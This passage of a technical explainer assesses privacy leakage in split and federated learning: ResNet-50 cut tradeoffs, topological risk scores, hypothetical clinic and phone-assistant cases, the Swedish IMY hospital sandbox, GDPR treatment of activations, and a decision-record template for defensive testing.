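Accuracy differs between cuts only if the client adds protection or keeps its pretrained layers fixed during training to save computation. Computation should be measured as the time and memory needed on the slowest device the system supports. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a prediction, since the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass.

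These measurements conflict in ResNet-50, the classifier that Ren and colleagues attacked with FIA-Flow. The table lists their results alongside two burdens that follow from the network's standard design. The cuts come after the third block of each stage.

| Cut in | Computation on the device | Numbers sent per photograph | Reconstructions with the right main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 19% | 802,816 | 70% |
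| Stage 2 | 39% | 401,408 | 70% |
| Stage 3 | 64% | 200,704 | 63% |
| Stage 4 | Nearly 100% | 100,352 | 18% |

The photograph contains 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). At each of the first three cuts, the client would send more numbers than that, and the server could still rebuild a recognizable copy. At the last cut, the server has only an averaging step and one fully connected layer left to run, about 0.05% of the computation. A client that has done the rest can finish the prediction itself and send nothing. So none of these four ResNet-50 cuts keeps the photograph private while leaving the server a substantial share of the computation.

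### Risk doesn't simply follow depth

Risk may not change smoothly from layer to layer, so testing a few cuts isn't a reliable way to estimate the risk at the layers between them. BettiSplit, which introduced a method for choosing cuts in July 2026, found that risk varies sharply between layers and doesn't simply follow depth. Some of the attacks described earlier also worked better at a deeper cut, including those on Stable Diffusion and Llama-2.

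BettiSplit's measure is topological. Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, and Betti numbers count them: $b_0$ is the number of separate pieces, $b_1$ the number of loops and $b_2$ the number of enclosed hollows. A ring, for example, has $b_0 = 1$ and $b_1 = 1$. A set of activations is only a cloud of points, so the usual approach is to join all points closer than some distance $r$, count the features, and repeat for larger values of $r$. Features that last over a wide range of $r$ probably belong to the data, while those that vanish quickly are probably noise.

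Suppose the private inputs are photographs of a mug from every side, which form a ring because the last view leads back to the first. If a layer keeps only the horizontal coordinate of each point on the ring, it flattens the ring into a line, and $b_1$, the number of loops, falls from 1 to 0. In this case, the change in topology reflects a loss of information, because most of the values the layer sends could come from either of two views.

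A change in Betti numbers doesn't always mean that a layer has removed private information. Photographs that differ only in viewing angle form a ring. If a layer sends that angle as a number from 0 to 360, the points form a line and $b_1$ falls to 0, but the attacker can still read off the exact view. A layer can also remove information without changing the Betti numbers. If the photographs also vary in camera height, they form a tube, and a layer that discards the height leaves a ring, which has one loop just as the tube does. Like FSInfo, a topological score can therefore help a tester choose which layers to attack first, but it can't show that a layer is safe.

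### A constructed example where no cut passes

The numbers in this example are invented. A clinic wants a tablet to classify X-rays with help from a server. The tablet can handle up to 20% of the network's computation. An attacker who sees no messages can produce pictures with an SSIM of 0.20, and the clinic has set its limit at 0.30. All three candidate cuts have acceptable accuracy and traffic.

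| Device computation | Best reconstruction (SSIM) | Share of the possible improvement over the baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 88% | Leaks too much |
| 15% | 0.60 | 50% | Leaks too much |
| 60% | 0.25 | 6% | Too much work for the tablet |

If a tester instead added computation and leakage to get one score per cut, the scores would be 0.92, 0.75 and 0.85. The tester would choose the 15% cut because it has the lowest score, even though its leakage is twice the limit. The procedure applies the leakage limit separately because a sum lets low computation offset high leakage.

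The clinic has four choices left.

**Protecting the message and testing again.** The 15% cut is the natural one to try, since it leaves 5% of the computation for a defence. Lowering the SSIM from 0.60 to 0.30 would be difficult, because the defence has to remove three quarters of the attacker's advantage over the baseline. LightSplit's best result against SDAR was a reduction from 0.83 to 0.37, on different images. The 2% cut looks even less promising, because Deng and colleagues point out that defences tend to damage a model most when the client runs only a few layers.

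Dividing the features among several servers, as PrivDFS does, might work better if the servers' operators don't cooperate. *From Split to Share* (2025) describes two additions to PrivDFS for stronger attackers. One trains the client's features against an attack that uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to reconstruct the inputs. The other divides the features differently for each user, so that an attack developed on one user doesn't work on another.

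If the clinic trusts a protected processor on the server (**trusted hardware**), the tablet can send the encrypted X-ray and the processor can run the whole network. The choice of cut then hardly matters, and the tablet does almost no computation. Before sending anything, the tablet's software has to check the processor's attestation, a cryptographic proof of what program is running.

With **federated updates**, no activation would leave the tablet during training, but the tablet would have to run every layer forwards and backwards. The forward pass alone takes five times the computation the tablet can handle, and a full training step takes about fifteen times. Training overnight could get around a limit on speed, but not one on memory. The clinic would also still need somewhere to run the finished model.

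**Running a smaller network entirely on the tablet** may be the best option, although it isn't usually listed as a cut. The full network is too large, but a tablet that can handle 20% of it can run an entire network a fifth of the size. The clinic should train a smaller model, perhaps using federated updates from several clinics, and compare its accuracy with that of the large one.

The small local model is the first option to try, because it's the only one that keeps X-rays private at prediction time even if somebody invents a better attack. If it isn't accurate enough for patients, trusted hardware is the next option. A defence at the 15% cut comes last, because it might take months of testing and still fail.

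### A phone assistant that sends hidden states

In a second hypothetical case, a company wants to offer a phone assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B. The phone runs the embedding layer and the first four of the model's 32 transformer layers, then sends a hidden state for each token to the company's server. The company wants to tell users that their messages never leave the phone.

The leakage test is quick because the weights are public and attacks such as SIPIT can recover a prompt exactly from its hidden states. Moving the cut to a deeper layer wouldn't reliably prevent this recovery. The assistant's answers are also exposed, as Gu and colleagues found with split models of this kind.

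The phone would also have to upload about 2,000 times as much data as it would if it sent the text. A hidden state in this model has 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 bytes at 16-bit precision, while the token it represents is typically about four letters long. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore takes roughly 4 kilobytes as text and 8 megabytes as hidden states. The company would save about an eighth of the server's computation, but the server would still be able to read the message.

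The company should therefore handle the hidden states as if they were the text:

- If its policy is to delete messages after 30 days, it deletes hidden states after 30 days too, including those in caches and backups.
- If engineers need permission to read a user's messages, they need the same permission to open a crash report that contains hidden states.
- If a user asks for a conversation to be deleted, the stored states go with it.
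- The privacy notice tells users that the server receives their messages in a form it can turn back into text.

Once the company accepts these rules, it has little reason to split the model. Gu and colleagues describe split models as a compromise between exposing data to an outside service and handling the heavy demands of running a large model locally. Here, splitting the model would still expose the user's data, and the phone would still have to run part of the model. A better design would run a small model on the phone for the most private tasks, such as searching messages, and send other requests as encrypted text to trusted hardware.

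### The Swedish hospital pilot

In 2022, two Swedish health care providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, were planning to use federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. They wanted to train a model together without showing each other their patients' records. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, chose it for its first regulatory sandbox, in which IMY gives legal advice before a project processes any personal data.

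IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) describes a plan in which the providers would agree on a model and its variables, such as sex, age and length of stay, and then train the model in rounds, with a central server combining their weights. The providers tried this during the pilot without real patient data.

The attacker IMY had in mind was the other provider, which would have the finished model and its own patients' records. The providers described two attacks:

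- In membership inference, the attacker trains a second model to tell from the shared model's predictions whether a record was in the training data. After removing its own patients, the attacker is left with records that probably came from the other provider. The attacker might learn, for example, that a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB has heart failure.
- In model inversion, the attacker invents a patient and changes the values until the predicted risk of readmission is close to 1. The attacker then concludes that a patient with those values was probably in the training data.

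The second attack is weak as IMY describes it. A risk score near 1 is a prediction that the patient will return, and a very ill patient who was never in the training data could get the same score. To show a leak, the attacker would have to do better on training records than on records of similar patients from a third hospital.

The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and would succeed in some cases, but IMY reports no success rate. In its *English Summary*, IMY called obtaining the other party's data "possible, albeit cumbersome" and concluded that the providers would be disclosing personal data to each other. That disclosure needs a legal basis. Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret, and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied. It thought each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its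 own patients' data.

There was also a more direct route to the other provider's data, which IMY didn't discuss. With only two participants, averaging hides nothing. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the two sets of weights and $p_A$ and $p_B$ their shares in the average, so the server returns $w = p_A w_A + p_B w_B$. Provider B knows everything in this equation except $w_A$, and can solve for it:

$$w_A = \frac{w - p_B w_B}{p_A}.$$

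Each provider can therefore read the other's exact weights after every round. Secure aggregation wouldn't help, because it still reveals the average. The providers would have to test their updates as if they sent them directly to each other. Since the data was tabular, the tests should include the exact-recovery methods for fully connected layers.

What happened next is less well documented. Valadi and colleagues write that the project ended without an extension as a result of IMY's review. They describe IMY's concern as gradient inversion, but the attacks in IMY's report are membership inference and model inversion. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, and another works at AI Sweden, so they have an interest in how people remember the case. Their experiments used images, so they can't show whether IMY was too cautious about a model of patient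 records.

Valadi and colleagues add that the official Swedish stance has since become more favourable. They cite *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), the report of a government inquiry (Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen). The inquiry wants public bodies to make more use of privacy-enhancing technologies, including federated learning, and considers them safeguards that organisations should use where appropriate. It found that few do so yet. Of the 23 public bodies that answered its survey, two had used federated learning.

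This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. The inquiry doesn't speak for IMY, but it repeats IMY's main worry, that it's hard to rule out a model memorising its training data. It recommends combining federated learning with other protections, and notes that the hospital pilot tested no such combination, which might have changed the outcome. IMY had itself suggested looking into differential privacy and less complex models, and had stressed that its conclusion didn't apply to every form of federated learning. For a shared government service, the inquiry prioritises secure multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a joint result on encrypted data.

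AI Sweden reports that a project called LeakPro followed the pilot, and Valadi and colleagues have published their attack code there. A hospital in the same position today can run attacks on its own model instead of relying on an estimate. An attacker can use the same code, so the 2022 estimate of a couple of weeks' work may already be too high.

### When a message counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about a person who can be identified. To decide whether someone can be identified, an organisation has to consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This test is close to the threat model described earlier.

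The EDPB (2024), the board of European data protection authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how this test applies to trained models. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining anyone's data from it, either by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. The assessment should cover the extra information an attacker could get, the cost and time involved, and current and likely future technology. Authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use.

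Much of the opinion's reasoning carries over to activations and gradients, although applying it to them is an inference because the opinion doesn't discuss either. The EDPB notes that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and a cut-layer activation reasonably fits that description.

An activation is easier to link to a person than a trained model is, because a model combines data from thousands of patients, whereas an activation in split inference normally comes from one. The server often knows which one, because it has to return the prediction to the right account or patient record. The activation then relates to an identified person even if no attack can rebuild the X-ray. A cut that passes the leakage limit reduces the harm the server could do, but it doesn't make the activation anonymous.

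Whether a message is personal data can also depend on who holds it. The Swedish inquiry, citing the EU's Court of Justice, concludes that data is not personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone in it. A hospital's messages might therefore be personal data for the hospital but not for the server's operator. To rely on this, the hospital would need to remove names and record numbers, and show that the operator has no reasonable way to link the messages back to patients. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, and the inquiry wanted those settled before considering new national rules.

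The two bodies seem to disagree about attacks that occasionally succeed. The EDPB asks that the chance of success be insignificant for every person. The inquiry argues that a few successes are to be expected and may be acceptable, because testers run thousands of attempts with more information than a real attacker would have. The inquiry's view is reasonable if the successes are lucky guesses spread evenly over the patients. But if repeated attacks keep exposing the same few patients, those patients have no real protection, even if the average success rate is low. This is a realistic worry because the peeling attack recovers the most unusual records first. Testers should run each attack several times and report the results for the worst-affected patients.

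An organisation that has to act before the law is settled could start from these cautious defaults, which are not legal rulings.

| Message | Treat it as | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states from a model with public weights | The text | The client removes or encrypts them |
| Activations from an early image layer | The image | Attacks fail, and nothing links the message to a person |
| One hospital's update | Patient data | Attacks fail for every patient, including the unusual ones |
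| A noisy sum of many clients' updates | Possibly anonymous | Somebody finds a participant who can subtract the rest, or the privacy parameter turns out to be too weak |

### The decision record

The EDPB expects an organisation that claims its model is anonymous to document the threat model, the protective measures and the test results, including who ran the tests, when and how. A similar record is useful for any message that leaves a device. Suppose the clinic in the first example buys faster tablets that can handle 60% of the computation and adopts the deepest cut. Its record might look like this.

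| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Send the activation at the 60% cut, for predictions only |
| Receiver | The server's operator, which also knows the patient's record number |
| Legal status | Personal data |
| Attacker in the tests | Follows the protocol, has the client's weights and 50,000 public X-rays |
| Attacks | Weight-based search, trained decoder, generator-based decoder |
| Result | Best SSIM 0.25, baseline 0.20, limit 0.30; worst patients listed separately |
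| Not tested | Attributes such as sex or a pacemaker; several X-rays of the same patient |
| Rejected | The 2% and 15% cuts, for leakage; the small local model, for accuracy |
| Storage | The server deletes each activation after returning the prediction |
| Responsible | A named person who can stop the system from sending |
| Next review | In six months, or after any event listed below |

The line for untested secrets matters as much as the result. In this record, it shows that the clinic still has tests to run, which the clinic should finish before any real X-ray leaves a tablet.

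The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. The record therefore needs to list the events that reopen the decision.

**The client's weights become known.** The company might publish them, an employee might leak them, or the server might copy them with an attack like the one in *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry*. The tester then has to run every attack that uses weights. The clinic avoided this by giving the attacker the weights from the start.

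**Somebody publishes a better attack.** SDAR, for example, recovered images at a cut where PCAT had nearly failed. If a clinic's best reconstruction scores only 0.05 below the limit, a slightly better attack could exceed it.

**Better auxiliary data appears.** FORA did much better when its auxiliary faces were closer to the private ones. If another hospital releases a large collection of X-rays from the same type of scanner, the clinic should retrain the decoders on it.

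**The cut or the model changes.** Moving the cut by one layer calls for a new test, even if the move is towards the server, because risk doesn't simply follow depth. A small redesign of the model can also change the risk. Valadi and colleagues recovered recognizable structure from the gradients of Swin-T but not from those of SwinV2-T, a later version that normalises at a different point in each block.

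**The batch size or training mode changes.** In the same experiments, adding a second image to the batch stopped the leak from Swin-T, and the ordinary ResNet-18 leaked only in inference mode. An engineer might change either setting to save memory without realising that it affects privacy, so the software should not start unless the settings match the record.

If a new test reveals a leak, the clinic can stop sending messages, but it can't recall the ones the server has already stored. It can limit the damage by checking that the server deletes what it receives. It should also keep a set of test activations made from public X-rays, so that it can try new attacks within days of their publication.
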